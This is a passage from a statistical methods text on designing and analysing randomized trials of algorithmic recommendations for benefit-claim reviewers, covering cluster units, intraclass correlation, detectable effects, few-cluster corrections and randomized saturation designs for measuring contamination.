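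A trial that randomizes sites to a package of changes cannot show which change worked. Woznitza and colleagues describe an earlier Scottish evaluation of different X-ray software in which the average time to treatment fell from 58 days to 51. The hospital had also added a radiologist, administrative support and a staff member to guide patients through the process, so the researchers could not attribute the drop to the software.

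RADICAL also has too few cancers to detect small effects on diagnosis. At LungIMPACT's rate of 0.6%, the 25,000 X-rays from the four-month window would include about 150 cancers. LungIMPACT had 558, and even that may have been too few to detect a 10-day reduction in time to diagnosis. Reporting time is a more realistic outcome, because about 8% of X-rays in the Glasgow sample were suspicious, which would give about 2,000 suspicious X-rays in the window.

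The software may limit the size of any effect in RADICAL. At the maker's thresholds, qXR flagged 43% to 50% of the X-rays that a panel of radiologists considered urgently suspicious (Duncan, Dudman and colleagues, 2026, *Flagging urgent suspicion of lung cancer with AI CXR algorithms*). If flagging brings a decision forward by 10 days, the average gain over all suspicious X-rays is at most 5 days, and less if the unflagged ones wait longer as a result. A null result from RADICAL could therefore reflect missed cases, too few sectors, or software that doesn't help.

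### The cluster crossover

A cluster crossover of offices works like the crossover of reviewers. Two of the agency's offices, chosen at random, use the software for the first three months. After a washout, the other two use it for the last three months.

Some offices use the software in the first half of the trial and the others use it in the second, so a general trend in errors can cancel out. Suppose the error rate would fall from 12% in the first half to 11% in the second without the software, and the software lowers it by 2 percentage points. The offices that start with the software have error rates of 10% with it and 11% without it, a difference of 1 point. The others have 12% without it and 9% with it, a difference of 3 points. The average of the two differences is the correct 2 points. If every office had used the software second, the estimate would have been 3 points.

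*Head Position in Stroke Trial (HeadPoST)* tested an intervention that suits a crossover design. It compared nursing stroke patients lying flat with nursing them sitting up, and a ward can switch positions for its next patients. Under the protocol, 140 hospitals would each treat 60 patients with ischaemic stroke in each position.

A crossover of offices suits human review less well. An office that has moved its reviewers to other work must bring them back, and carryover biases the results just as it does in a crossover of reviewers. The design is reasonable for a reversible change in procedure, such as a new way of moving urgent claims to the front of the queue.

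### What can go wrong

With two offices in each arm, there are only six possible draws, and an unlucky draw can determine the result. Suppose the four offices have past error rates of 7%, 9%, 11% and 13%. In two of the six draws, one arm gets the two best offices, and the arms' average error rates start 4 percentage points apart. Another two draws leave a gap of 2 points. The agency could allow only the two balanced draws, which put 7% and 13% together, but a test based on the draw could then provide almost no evidence of an effect. Adjusting for past error rates helps more in a trial with dozens of sites.

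Trials can also lose sites after randomization. *Rationale and design of the GOLDEN BRIDGE II* says that the researchers randomized 80 hospitals, three more than the final report includes. If all three were average-sized hospitals in the software arm, about 18% of their patients would have had to have a new vascular event to erase the difference between the arms. That is more than four times the control rate, so the missing hospitals probably don't explain the main result. In a four-office trial, losing one office would leave one arm with a single office. The HeadPoST researchers allowed in advance for 10% to 15% of hospitals failing to recruit.

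Staff who know their site's arm may also enrol people selectively. Suppose a tenth of stroke patients have twice the risk of the others, and the average risk is 3.9%. If the software hospitals enrolled none of these high-risk patients, their rate would be 3.5% even if the software had no effect. That would account for about a third of the difference that Zhang and colleagues found. A benefits agency can avoid this problem by counting every claim in its records. It should also assign each claim to an office based on the claimant's address on a date before the trial, so that staff can't move difficult claims.

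RADICAL's primary outcome is open to a similar bias because it covers only suspicious X-rays, and the software can change which X-rays radiologists call suspicious. One radiologist told Steel and colleagues about seeking a second opinion on young people's X-rays that the radiologist would have called normal without qXR. If the extra cases are mild and take longer to settle, the average time can rise even if no patient waits longer. Measuring the time for every X-ray avoids this bias but dilutes the effect.

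Finally, sites can contaminate each other if they share staff. If the agency's reviewers cover holidays in other offices, a reviewer can bring the software's rules of thumb into a control office. A shared fraud team can pass delays from one arm to the other. The agency can ban reviewers from covering across arms during the trial, or treat offices that share people as one site, which leaves even fewer units. Randomizing RADICAL's nine hospitals instead of its three sectors would have allowed far more possible orders, but hospitals that share a reporting team can't split its work between two arms.

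## Sample size and analysis for each unit

Randomizing larger units raises the minimum detectable effect (MDE), the smallest true difference that a trial would find with a stated probability, here 80%. The calculations below also allow a 5% risk of finding a difference that does not exist. The agency decides 19,200 cases whichever unit it randomizes, but under comparison B its MDE ranges from about 1 to about 16 percentage points, depending on the unit.

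### Why more cases per reviewer soon stop helping

The intraclass correlation (ICC), introduced earlier as the correlation between two cases with the same reviewer, is also the share of the outcome's variance that lies between clusters, such as reviewers. If reviewers' true error rates have a standard deviation of 4.2 points instead of the 3 assumed earlier, the agency's ICC is 0.0018/0.09 = 0.02 instead of 0.01.

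If a reviewer decides m cases, each with variance σ², the variance of the total number of errors has two parts. The m cases contribute mσ², and the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of cases contribute ICC × σ² each. Dividing by m² gives the variance of the reviewer's error rate:

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,\big[\,1+(m-1)\,\text{ICC}\,\big]$$

The bracketed term is the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance. With 800 cases per reviewer and an ICC of 0.02, the design effect is 17, so the agency's 19,200 cases carry about as much information as 1,130 independent cases.

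The same variance can also be written as

$$\sigma^2\left[\,\text{ICC}+\frac{1-\text{ICC}}{m}\,\right]$$

Adding cases per reviewer shrinks only the second term, because the first is the real difference between reviewers. At an ICC of 0.02, the two terms are equal at 49 cases per reviewer, which the agency's reviewers reach on their second day. The table shows the MDE when the agency randomizes its 24 reviewers and auditors check a given number of each reviewer's decisions.

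| Decisions checked per reviewer | MDE, percentage points |
|---|---|
| 40 (one day's work) | 7.6 |
| 200 | 5.7 |
| 800 (the whole trial) | 5.2 |
| 1,600 (a trial twice as long) | 5.2 |
| No limit | 5.1 |

Auditing a random quarter of the decisions raises the minimum detectable effect (MDE) only from 5.2 points to 5.7 if the agency randomizes reviewers, but doubles it from 1.2 points to 2.4 if the agency randomizes cases.

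Only adding reviewers would help much. The agency would need about 150 reviewers with 800 cases each to detect a 2-point difference. A trial with the medians from Wang and Baiocchi's review, 89 decision-makers and 28 decisions each, has only about 2,500 decisions. At the same ICC and error rate, it could detect a 4.2-point difference, which is smaller than the agency could detect with 19,200 cases spread over 24 reviewers.

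### The detectable effect for each unit

For two equal arms of n cases each, the formula in J-PAL's *Power calculations*, a guide from a research centre that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes, becomes

$$\text{MDE}=(t_{0.975}+t_{0.80})\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\,\big[1+(m-1)\,\text{ICC}\big]}$$

The square root is the standard error of the difference between the arms. The two t values come from Student's t distribution. Their sum is 2.80 when there are thousands of units and larger when there are few units, because the analyst then has to estimate the variation between units from little data.

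The table applies the formula to comparison B, with σ² = 0.09 and n = 9,600. In addition to the four candidate units, it includes the reviewer-day, where each reviewer is randomly and independently assigned each day to work with or without recommendations. The ICCs are assumed. The ICC for reviewer-days excludes lasting differences between reviewers, which mostly cancel because every reviewer works in both arms.

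| Unit | Clusters | Cases in each | Assumed ICC | Design effect | Standard error (points) | Sum of t values | MDE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 19,200 | 1 | none | 1.0 | 0.43 | 2.80 | 1.2 |
| Reviewer-days | 480 | 40 | 0.005 | 1.2 | 0.47 | 2.81 | 1.3 |
| Days | 20 | 960 | 0.002 | 2.9 | 0.74 | 2.96 | 2.2 |
| Reviewers | 24 | 800 | 0.02 | 17.0 | 1.78 | 2.93 | 5.2 |
| Offices | 4 | 4,800 | 0.01 | 49.0 | 3.03 | 5.36 | 16 |

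A minimum detectable effect (MDE) of 16 points is larger than the whole error rate, so even eliminating every error would not reach it. A trial that randomizes reviewers could barely detect the effect of recommendations that halve the errors. A two-period crossover of reviewers would have a much smaller MDE, about 2.0 points, if 80% of the intraclass correlation (ICC) persists from one period to the next.

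The estimates for larger units depend heavily on the ICC.

| Unit | MDE if the ICC is half as large | MDE as assumed | MDE if the ICC is twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer-days | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Days | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Reviewers | 3.8 | 5.2 | 7.3 |
| Offices | 12 | 16 | 23 |

For reviewers, the "half as large" column matches the 3-point spread in the earlier examples.

The office trial would have a large MDE even if the ICC were low. Suppose the offices differ only because they employ different reviewers, six in each. The ICC between cases in the same office is then 0.02/6, or 0.0033, and the standard error is the same as when the agency randomizes reviewers. The MDE is still 9.6 points, compared with 5.2 when randomizing reviewers, because with four offices the t values add up to 5.36.

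Cases that get the wrong treatment raise the MDE further. J-PAL divides the MDE by the difference between the shares of the treatment and control arms that receive the treatment. In the earlier example in which reviewers carry over a tenth of claims, those shares are 95% and 5%, and the MDE for randomized days rises from 2.2 to 2.4 points.

Randomizing small clusters adds little to the required sample size, as an English trial of breast screening illustrates. Two readers examine each batch of about 40 women's mammograms, normally in the same order, so both may be tired when they reach the same images. In *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2014) describe a plan to randomize batches and have the second reader work backwards in one arm. With an ICC of 0.002, they put the design effect at 1.09 (the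 formula gives 1.08), which raised the sample from 501,361 women per arm to 546,890. The trial needed so many women because cancer is rare and the researchers wanted to detect a rise from 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women to 8.3.

### Finding a realistic ICC

Professionals' judgements differ far more from person to person than is assumed in the table. The closest published match to the agency is the Dutch disability-benefit system, in which a physician assesses each claimant. Schellart, Mulders and colleagues (2011), in *Inter-doctor variations in the assessment of functional incapacities by insurance physicians*, analysed 83,755 assessments by 196 physicians in 27 offices. After adjustment for claimants' characteristics, the ICC between physicians was 0.07 for finding that a claimant had no lasting capacity to work or could work only limited hours, and 0.12 for a score of how severe the limitations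 were. The ICC between offices was at most 0.016. One physician found no lasting capacity or limited hours for 8.6% of claimants and another for 83.3%, though that range also reflects differences between their claimants.

Medical decisions show a similar pattern. In *Patient and physician factors associated with Oncotype DX and adjuvant chemotherapy utilization*, a study of breast cancer care in New Hampshire, the ICC between physicians was 0.07 for whether a patient received a genetic test of the tumour and 0.33 for whether patients with a low test score received chemotherapy. ICCs between hospitals ranged from 0.02 to 0.14.

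However, these figures are for decisions, and the agency's outcome is errors. Suppose half of all claims deserve approval. A strict reviewer wrongly refuses 8% of claims and wrongly approves 2%, while a lenient reviewer wrongly refuses 2% and wrongly approves 8%. The strict reviewer approves 44% of claims and the lenient one approves 56%, yet both get 10% wrong. The ICC for errors can therefore be much lower than the ICC for approvals. ICCs for patients' health are also lower. *Clustering of continuous and binary outcomes at the general practice level* reports a median ICC of 0.016 between general practices across 55 outcomes from 17 trials, although a tenth of the outcomes had an ICC above 0.08.

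If the agency instead used the share of claimants found unable to work as its outcome, the Dutch ICC of 0.07 would apply. With 24 randomized reviewers and a base rate of 35%, the MDE would be about 15 percentage points.

The agency's own records are a better guide to the ICC than any of these studies. Suppose auditors have checked 200 past decisions by each reviewer, and the 24 error rates have a standard deviation of 4.7 points, or a variance of 0.0022. Chance alone produces a variance of 0.09/200 = 0.00045. Subtracting this from 0.0022 and dividing by 0.09 gives an ICC of about 0.02. This estimate is valid only if the reviewers had similar claims. It is also rough, because with 24 reviewers its 95% interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.04, the same range as in the table of halved and doubled values.

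### Adjusting for past error rates

The agency can use past audits to match reviewers before the trial and to adjust the results afterward. The analyst predicts each reviewer's error rate in the trial from their past rate, then compares the two arms on how far their actual rates differ from the predictions. With 200 past decisions per reviewer, about 80% of the variance in the measured past rates reflects real differences between reviewers, and the rest is chance. If reviewers' accuracy has not changed since the audits, the adjustment removes 80% of the variance between them, and the minimum detectable effect (MDE) falls from 5.2 points to 2.6. If their true error rates in the two periods correlate at 0.8, the adjustment removes only 0.8² × 80%, or 51%, and the MDE is 3.8 points.

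Real gains may be smaller. In the general-practice trials, adjusting for patients' starting values lowered the median ICC only from 0.016 to 0.011. Adjusting for age, seniority or attitudes is a poor substitute for adjusting for past error rates. Schellart and colleagues surveyed their physicians on all three, and the answers explained only about 1% of the variation.

### Comparison A: reviewers in one arm only

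Under comparison A, only the review arm has clusters. Statisticians call this a partially nested trial. Such trials are common in medicine, for instance when researchers compare group therapy with a drug. Candlish, Teare and colleagues (2018), in *Appropriate statistical methods for analysing partially nested randomised controlled trials*, stress that both the design and the analysis must allow for differences between the therapists or groups.

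Roberts, Batistatou and Roberts (2015), in *Design and analysis of trials with a partially nested design*, give the standard error for a yes-or-no outcome. The design effect applies to the clustered arm alone:

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n_A}+\frac{p_R(1-p_R)}{n_R}\,\big[1+(m-1)\,\text{ICC}\big]}$$

If the agency randomizes cases, each of its 24 reviewers decides 400 of the 9,600 cases in the review arm. With an error rate of 10% in both the review and automated-only arms and an intraclass correlation of 0.02, the design effect is 9.0 and the standard error is 0.97 points. The minimum detectable effect rises from 1.2 points to about 2.7, or 2.8 after a correction for having only 24 reviewers. If the agency instead randomizes reviewers' queues, so that 12 reviewers decide 800 cases each, the minimum detectable effect is about 4 points.

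#### These reviewers or reviewers in general

The MDE for case randomization depends on what the agency wants to learn. It is 1.2 points if the agency only asks whether its present 24 reviewers beat the algorithm, because all 24 took part and their differences in skill add no uncertainty. If the agency wants to know whether review will still be worthwhile after staff have left, or in another region, the MDE is 2.7 points. The 24 are then a sample from a larger pool, and a different 24 might have done better or worse.

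Radiology researchers make the same distinction when several doctors read the same scans. In *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, Hillis and Schartz (2018) explain that treating readers as "fixed" limits the conclusions to the doctors in the study, while treating them as "random" extends the conclusions to similar doctors. Their example is a study to detect a 0.05 difference between two kinds of heart scan on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If readers are treated as random, the study needs 170 cases with six readers or 213 with five, but even 2,000 cases are too few with three. Treating readers as fixed requires considerably fewer cases. Hillis and Schartz advise using at least four or five readers for any claim about readers in general.

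Treating observers as random rather than fixed can change a study's conclusion. *Evaluation of deep‐learning image reconstruction for chest CT examinations* compared image quality as judged by five observers, treating them first as fixed and then as random. In the second analysis, the new method's advantage on two of the questions was no longer significant for full-dose scans.

The distinction between these 24 reviewers and reviewers in general matters less under comparison B if the agency randomizes cases, because each reviewer then serves as his or her own control. It still matters somewhat because recommendations may help some reviewers more than others. If the benefit varies between reviewers with a standard deviation of 2 points, the minimum detectable effect is about 1.7 points for reviewers in general, compared with 1.2 for these 24.

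#### A model that finds effects where none exist

Roberts and colleagues warn against a natural way to analyse comparison A, which is to fit a logistic regression of the log odds of an error with a term for each reviewer in the review arm only. In a simulated data set with 800,000 cases and an ICC of 0.05, this model estimated the odds of an error as about 19% lower in the clustered arm, even though both arms had a 10% error rate.

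The model's estimate is wrong because it compares a typical reviewer's error rate with the average error rate across cases in the other arm. Two reviewers with error rates of 5% and 18% average 11.5%, but the midpoint of their log odds corresponds to an error rate of only 9.7%. At the agency's assumed ICC of 0.02, the same mistake would make reviewers look roughly 0.8 percentage points better than they are.

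Treating each automated case as a cluster of one avoids this problem, since both arms then have the same kind of term. *Recommendations for the analysis of individually randomised controlled trials with clustering* favours this coding because ordinary software can handle it, but the recommendation is based on trials with continuous outcomes and low ICCs. A simpler option is to reduce the review arm to 24 error rates and compare them with the individual automated cases using the Satterthwaite test, a t-test that allows for unequal variances.

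Even that test can favour one side. Roberts and colleagues simulated trials with ten clusters of ten cases, a 10% event rate and an ICC of 0.1. The test's total false positive rate was close to 5%, but four times as many false positives fell in one direction as in the other. If the clustered arm has few errors by chance, its error rates also look unusually consistent, which makes the difference seem more certain than it is. At the agency, false findings would therefore tend to favour the reviewers. The imbalance shrinks with more clusters. A likelihood ratio test in a logistic model with a term for every cluster performed best overall.

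### Analysing the trial as the agency randomized it

The analyst should cluster standard errors by the unit that was randomized. In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue that there are two good reasons to adjust. The first is that the trial randomly assigned whole clusters to arms, and the second is that the clusters in the data are a sample from a larger population. Similarity between cases is not in itself a reason. If the agency randomizes cases under comparison B and only wants to know about its own reviewers, neither reason applies, and the analyst can use ordinary standard errors. If it randomizes reviewers, the first reason applies. If it wants to generalize to other reviewers, the second applies, whatever unit it randomized.

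If the agency randomizes reviewers but the analyst treats the 19,200 cases as separate assignments, the analysis gives a standard error of 0.43 points when the true one is 1.78. If the recommendations had no effect, about 63% of trials would then show a significant one, instead of 5%. With the ICCs assumed above, the same mistake gives a false-positive rate of 78% when the agency randomizes offices, 25% when it randomizes days and 7% when it randomizes reviewer-days.

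The English mammography trial planned to include the batch in its statistical model only if doing so explained enough of the variation. Dropping it would probably have done little harm, since the type I error rate would have been about 5.9% at the assumed ICC. But the trial randomized batches, so it is safer to keep them in the model however much variation they explain.

#### Few clusters

Two methods are common for clustered data. A mixed model adds an unknown term for each cluster and estimates how much these terms vary. Generalised estimating equations (GEE) usually come with cluster-robust standard errors, calculated from how far whole clusters depart from their arm's average. Both methods work well with many clusters. With few, the arm's average lies too close to the clusters used to calculate it, so the estimated uncertainty is too small.

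Kahan, Forbes and colleagues (2016), in *Increased risk of type I errors in cluster randomised trials*, simulated 50,000 trials of a treatment with no effect for each of several designs. With six clusters, mixed models gave a significant result in about 8.5% of trials and GEE in 18.5%. Even with 70 clusters, the rates were between 5.5% and 6.0%. The rate stayed below 5.2% throughout for methods with a correction for few clusters and for a plain comparison of one average per cluster.

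Kahan and colleagues then reanalysed TRIGGER, a trial of two blood-transfusion policies with 936 patients in six hospitals. Every method estimated that the restrictive policy used 0.7 fewer units of blood per patient, but the uncertainty around that estimate differed between methods.

| Analysis of TRIGGER | 95% interval for the difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring hospitals | −1.1 to −0.4 | below 0.001 |
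| GEE, no correction | −1.2 to −0.2 | 0.01 |
| Mixed model, no correction | −1.2 to −0.2 | 0.01 |
| Mixed model, corrected | −1.4 to 0.0 | 0.04 |
| One average per hospital | −1.6 to 0.3 | 0.12 |
| GEE, corrected | −1.8 to 0.4 | 0.15 |

Kahan and colleagues judged 64 of 99 cluster trials published in 2011 to be at risk of too many false positives. Fourteen of these did not report allowing for clustering. The other 50 had fewer than 40 clusters and reported no correction for having so few.

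With 24 randomized reviewers, the simplest sound analysis is a t-test on one error rate per reviewer. Because every reviewer decides the same number of cases, this test performs almost as well as a more elaborate model.

If the analyst prefers a regression on single cases, the standard errors need correcting. Sun, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Getting it right*, simulated trials with 10 to 50 clusters and a yes-or-no outcome. For differences in risk, a correction by Kauermann and Carroll usually kept false positives near 5% when the p-value came from a t distribution rather than a normal one. It was less reliable for rare outcomes with a high ICC. They also applied the correction to ten villages from a trial of stroke care in China, where the estimated benefit stayed at 18 percentage points but the p-value rose from 0.040 to 0.059.

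When each reviewer works in both arms, as in a crossover or with randomized reviewer-days, the model needs one term for the reviewer and another for the reviewer's period or day. Without the second term, an analyst would count 40 cases from a reviewer's bad day as 40 independent observations. *Cluster randomized crossover trials with very few clusters but multiple periods* (2026) found in simulations that models with this term generally gave the best protection against false positives when results within a cluster (here, a reviewer) varied from period to period. The simulations covered continuous outcomes, and protection could be worse when the outcome is reviewer errors.

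#### Testing against the draws that could have happened

A permutation test avoids most of these assumptions by using the random draw. It works like the spillover test in the Dane County trial, but the computer relabels the reviewers with every assignment the draw could have produced and recalculates the difference between the arms each time.

The list of assignments has to include only those the draw could have produced. If the agency picked 12 of its 24 reviewers at random, there are about 2.7 million possible assignments, and the computer can use a random sample of them. If it paired reviewers by past error rate and drew one from each pair, there are 2<sup>12</sup>, or 4,096. If it randomized days while balancing weekdays, only schedules that satisfy the balancing rule count. The analyst can keep the precision gained from past audits by subtracting each reviewer's predicted error rate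 from the observed rate before running the test.

*Evaluating Informative Cluster Size in Cluster Randomized Trials* (2025) studied a related question, whether a treatment's effect depends on cluster size. In its simulations, randomization-based tests kept false positives near 5% at every number of clusters tested, while one of the model-based tests needed about 70 clusters to do so.

A permutation test of whether the treatment had any effect remains valid even if the arms contaminate each other, but it doesn't remove the bias that contamination causes in the estimated effect.

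Like the four-office and three-sector trials described earlier, a trial with six offices has too few possible assignments for a permutation test to reach significance. Six offices allow 20 assignments, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 0.10. Eight offices allow 70 assignments and a p-value as low as 0.03. TRIGGER had six hospitals, so if any three of them could have been assigned the restrictive policy, a permutation test could not have produced the p-value of 0.04 that the corrected mixed model gave. The mixed model assumes that differences between hospitals follow a normal distribution, which six hospitals are too few to check.

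## Measuring contamination with pilots and two-level designs

Randomizing larger units reduces precision, so the agency should do it only if contamination is large enough to matter. The examples so far have assumed how large contamination is. A two-level design measures it, and ordinary trial records give cheaper but rougher evidence.

### The two-level design

The agency first randomly assigns each reviewer a level, which is the share of their cases that will come with a recommendation. Eight reviewers get 0%, eight get 50% and eight get 100%. It then randomizes cases, but only for the reviewers at 50%, who each decide 400 cases with a recommendation and 400 without.

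Economists call the share treated the saturation and the design a randomized saturation design. *Optimizing Randomized and Deterministic Saturation Designs under Interference* (2022) points out that simpler designs are special cases of this one. An agency that gives every reviewer the same saturation is randomizing cases, and one that uses only 0% and 100% is randomizing reviewers.

The error rates below follow from the invented accuracy figures in the section on workload, trust and skill, assuming reviewers at 50% fall halfway between people who never use the algorithm and people who always do.

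| Reviewer's level | Errors without a recommendation | Errors with a recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | no such cases |
| 50% | 12% | 8% |
| 100% | no such cases | 9% |

Each pair of cells answers a different question.

| Comparison | Error rates | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted cases, 50% level against 0% | 12% and 10% | Contamination of untreated cases: 2 points more errors |
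| Assisted cases, 100% level against 50% | 9% and 8% | Effect of heavier exposure on treated cases: 1 point more errors |
| Assisted against unassisted cases, both at the 50% level | 8% and 12% | What a case-randomized trial would report: 4 points fewer errors |
| 100% level against 0% | 9% and 10% | Full-deployment effect: 1 point fewer errors |

A case-randomized trial would overstate the benefit by 3 points. Two of those points arise because exposure to the algorithm has made reviewers' unassisted work worse, and the third because reviewers make worse use of its recommendations when they see them on every case.

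The agency needs both contamination comparisons. In Raji and Liu's models, exposure changes how readily a judge follows a recommendation but not the judge's unassisted decisions. Comparing only unassisted cases would therefore detect no contamination, even though the case-randomized estimate could be off by 4 points. In one version of their model, the judge follows the algorithm only after seeing recommendations on more than a certain share of past cases. If that share were 60%, reviewers at the 50% level would ignore the recommendations and reviewers at 100% would follow them all. Adding a 75% level would help locate the threshold but leave fewer reviewers at each level.

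Under comparison A, the level is the share of a reviewer's cases that bypass review. With the earlier figures, reviewers get 10% of their cases wrong at the 0% level and 8% at the 50% level, because they have half as many cases to review. That 2-point gap is the contamination through workload. The algorithm gets 13% wrong at any level, so the agency can leave out the 100% level and compare 13% with the 10% error rate of fully loaded reviewers.

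Liu, Shaikh and Zhong (2026), in *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs*, set out two assumptions behind these comparisons. The first is that treatment in one cluster does not affect another. This fails if a reviewer with 100% of cases treated passes on tips to a colleague with 0% treated, and the design then understates contamination because the 0% group is contaminated too. The second is that the number of treated cases in a cluster matters but not which cases they are. That is doubtful if a bad recommendation on the first morning damages trust more than one in the third week.

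### What 24 reviewers can reveal

With the ICC of 0.02 assumed earlier, the comparison of unassisted cases at the 50% and 0% levels has a standard error of 2.2 points. The agency would probably miss the 2-point contamination in the example, and would need about 240 reviewers for an 80% chance of detecting it. If auditors had checked 200 past decisions per reviewer and reviewers' accuracy had stayed stable, the standard error would fall to 1.1 points and 66 reviewers would be enough. *Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects* (2020) gives a general method for such planning.

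The design also makes the main result less precise. Only 16 of the 24 reviewers contribute to the full-deployment comparison, so its standard error is 2.2 points, compared with 1.8 when the agency puts 12 reviewers in each arm.

A permutation test suits such small groups, but the analyst can't redraw the whole trial. That would give some unassisted cases a recommendation, and the hypothesis of no contamination doesn't imply how those cases would have turned out. Liu, Shaikh and Zhong instead keep the chosen cases unassisted and reshuffle only the reviewers' levels. The analyst takes the 400 unassisted cases of each reviewer at 50% and a random 400 from each reviewer at 0%, computes one error rate per reviewer, and compares the observed difference between the groups with the differences under all 12,870 ways of dividing 16 reviewers into two groups of eight. In their simulations, based on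 a cash-transfer experiment in 41 areas of Malawi, this test falsely detected spillovers in about 5% of trials, the intended rate. An ordinary regression with clustered standard errors did so in 5% to 14%, depending on the outcome.

### From job placement to clinics

*Identification and Estimation of Spillover Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2017) cites the economist Tomas Philipson's 2000 proposal to randomize both across and within communities. The best-known application is a trial of a French programme that helped young, educated job seekers find work. In *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?* (2013), Crépon, Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned each of 235 local labour markets a share of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, then offered the programme to that share of its eligible job seekers.

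Crépon and colleagues found that, after eight months, job seekers helped by the programme were more likely to have a stable job than those who were not. But the gains did not last and came partly at the expense of the job seekers who were not helped, especially where jobs were scarce. The programme had very little net benefit. A trial that randomized only individuals would have counted the control group's losses as part of the gain. A shared fraud specialist could distort the agency's trial in the same way.

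Liu, Shaikh and Zhong list 16 studies that use this or a closely related design. Only one of them assigned levels to clinicians, and none tested algorithmic advice. Wang and Baiocchi's tally of 274 trials of algorithmic assistance has no category for randomizing reviewers to different levels and then randomizing each reviewer's cases.

*The design of the Dutch EASYcare study* (Melis, van Eijken and colleagues, 2005) describes a clinical example, a trial of a nurse-led programme for frail elderly people. The researchers secretly divided 54 general practitioners into two groups. About 80% of each doctor's patients got the programme in one group, and about 20% in the other. Randomizing patients half and half would have risked contamination. If the researchers had randomized only doctors, each doctor would have known after the first patient what every later patient would get, and doctors with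 only control patients might have stopped referring anyone.

This version reduces contamination but doesn't measure it. In Wang and Baiocchi's automation-bias model, an 80/20 split would cut the 4-point bias of a case-randomized trial to about 2.6 points. The agency also couldn't keep a reviewer's level secret. The Dutch doctors referred about three patients each over 21 months, while a reviewer with 40 cases a day would see about 32 recommendations on the first day at one level and 8 at the other. The agency needs secrecy less, though, because no one recruits its cases.

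Raji and Liu say that two-level designs are still rare in studies of algorithmic advice, and cite Gohil, Septimus and colleagues (2021), *INSPIRE-ASP Pneumonia Trial*, as an exception in health care. But that trial randomized only hospitals, not the patients within them. According to the full account in Gohil, Septimus and colleagues (2024), *Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Pneumonia*, the researchers paired 59 American hospitals by their past records and randomly assigned one of each pair to use software that advised doctors against broad-spectrum antibiotics when a patient's estimated risk of a resistant infection was below 10%. Whether a patient in those hospitals triggered the advice depended on the doctor's orders and the patient's estimated risk.

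Use of the broader antibiotics fell by 28.4% relative to the other hospitals. The researchers treated hospitals that shared clinicians as one unit. This is a good precaution against contamination, but the trial could not measure how much contamination would have occurred without it. Raji and Liu may be using the term "two-level" loosely, because the scheme in their two-judge example has no level between 0% and 100%.

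Trials can also measure contamination by randomizing some participants individually and others in clusters. Magill and colleagues found four trials that did this. Contamination should shrink the effect in the individually randomized part, but the effect was smaller there for only 8 of 21 outcomes, with one tie. Either there was less contamination than the researchers feared, or the clusters failed to prevent it, or cluster randomization introduced its own biases. In one of the trials, 8% of control patients used an electric toothbrush under individual allocation and 5% under cluster allocation, so most of the apparent contamination was probably ordinary use that would have occurred without a trial.

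### Cheaper checks

An agency that randomizes cases can compare reviewers' unassisted decisions during the trial with their decisions before it. Because each reviewer serves as their own control, the standard error is about 0.5 points with 200 audited past decisions per reviewer. The agency could detect a change of 1.5 points, which is much smaller than the two-level design could detect with the same staff. But the effects of anything else that changed in the same month could be mistaken for contamination, as in the Polish colonoscopy study. Reviewers who never see recommendations would reveal such changes only if they were chosen at random, and comparing the two groups adds back most of the noise. If exposure affects only trust in recommendations, the comparison will miss it, because unassisted decisions won't change.

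The analyst can also plot the effect of recommendations against the number the reviewer has already seen. A rising or falling line suggests that habits are forming, but habits may form too quickly for the plot to show them. In the automation-bias model with a memory of 0.99 per case, the effect drifts by 4 points, and more than half of that drift occurs, on average, in the first week. The first and last weeks then differ by only 1.7 points, which is smaller than the roughly 3.4 points the agency could reliably detect. A flat line also can't rule out a difference between half and full exposure, for the same reason as the Dane County spillover test.

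If the agency randomizes days, it can detect influences that fade within a day by comparing the first hours after a switch with the last. With a memory of 0.95, the previous day's influence falls to about 14% by the fortieth case, so morning and afternoon should look different. With a memory of 0.999, it falls by only 4%, so the two halves of the day would look the same even though the contamination continued. Reviewers also tire in the afternoon, so the analyst should compare the change from morning to afternoon on days after a switch with the change on days when the arm stayed the same.

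Timing each review takes almost no work, because the software can log when a case opens and closes. In the earlier example, where reviewers put the time saved by assistance into unassisted cases, a log would show those reviews growing from 12 minutes to 16 on the first day, well before auditors could find a change in errors. Logs don't record changes in how people think, though. A reviewer who has stopped checking payslips but reads the rest of the file more slowly may take as long as before.

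Finally, supervisors can record how often reviewers ask about the other arm, for instance whether the software would have flagged a claim. Ten of the trials that Magill and colleagues reviewed monitored clinicians similarly, through supervision or recordings of therapy sessions. Frequent questions are a warning, but they can't be converted into percentage points, and reviewers who have already learned the algorithm's rules have no reason to ask.

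### How much contamination justifies a larger unit

The agency can weigh bias against chance error by combining them into a typical error, the square root of the sum of the squared bias and the squared standard error. Randomizing cases gives a standard error of 0.43 points, plus any bias from contamination. Randomizing reviewers gives a standard error of about 1.8 points and no bias if reviewers don't influence each other.

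| Bias from randomizing cases | Typical error, cases | Typical error, reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| 1.7 points | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1 point | 1.1 | 1.8 |

The agency should randomize reviewers if the bias is 4 points and cases if it is 1 point. The break-even is 1.7 points, higher than the 1.2 in the section on randomizing cases because reviewers differ more in this example. If good records from past audits cut the standard error from randomizing reviewers to 0.9 points, the break-even falls to about 0.8, and randomizing reviewers is slightly better even at 1 point of bias.

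Even when a case-randomized trial has the smaller typical error, its 95% confidence interval can be misleading. With 1 point of bias and a standard error of 0.43, the interval would contain the full-deployment effect only 36% of the time. The agency should therefore report the interval together with the bias it considers plausible.

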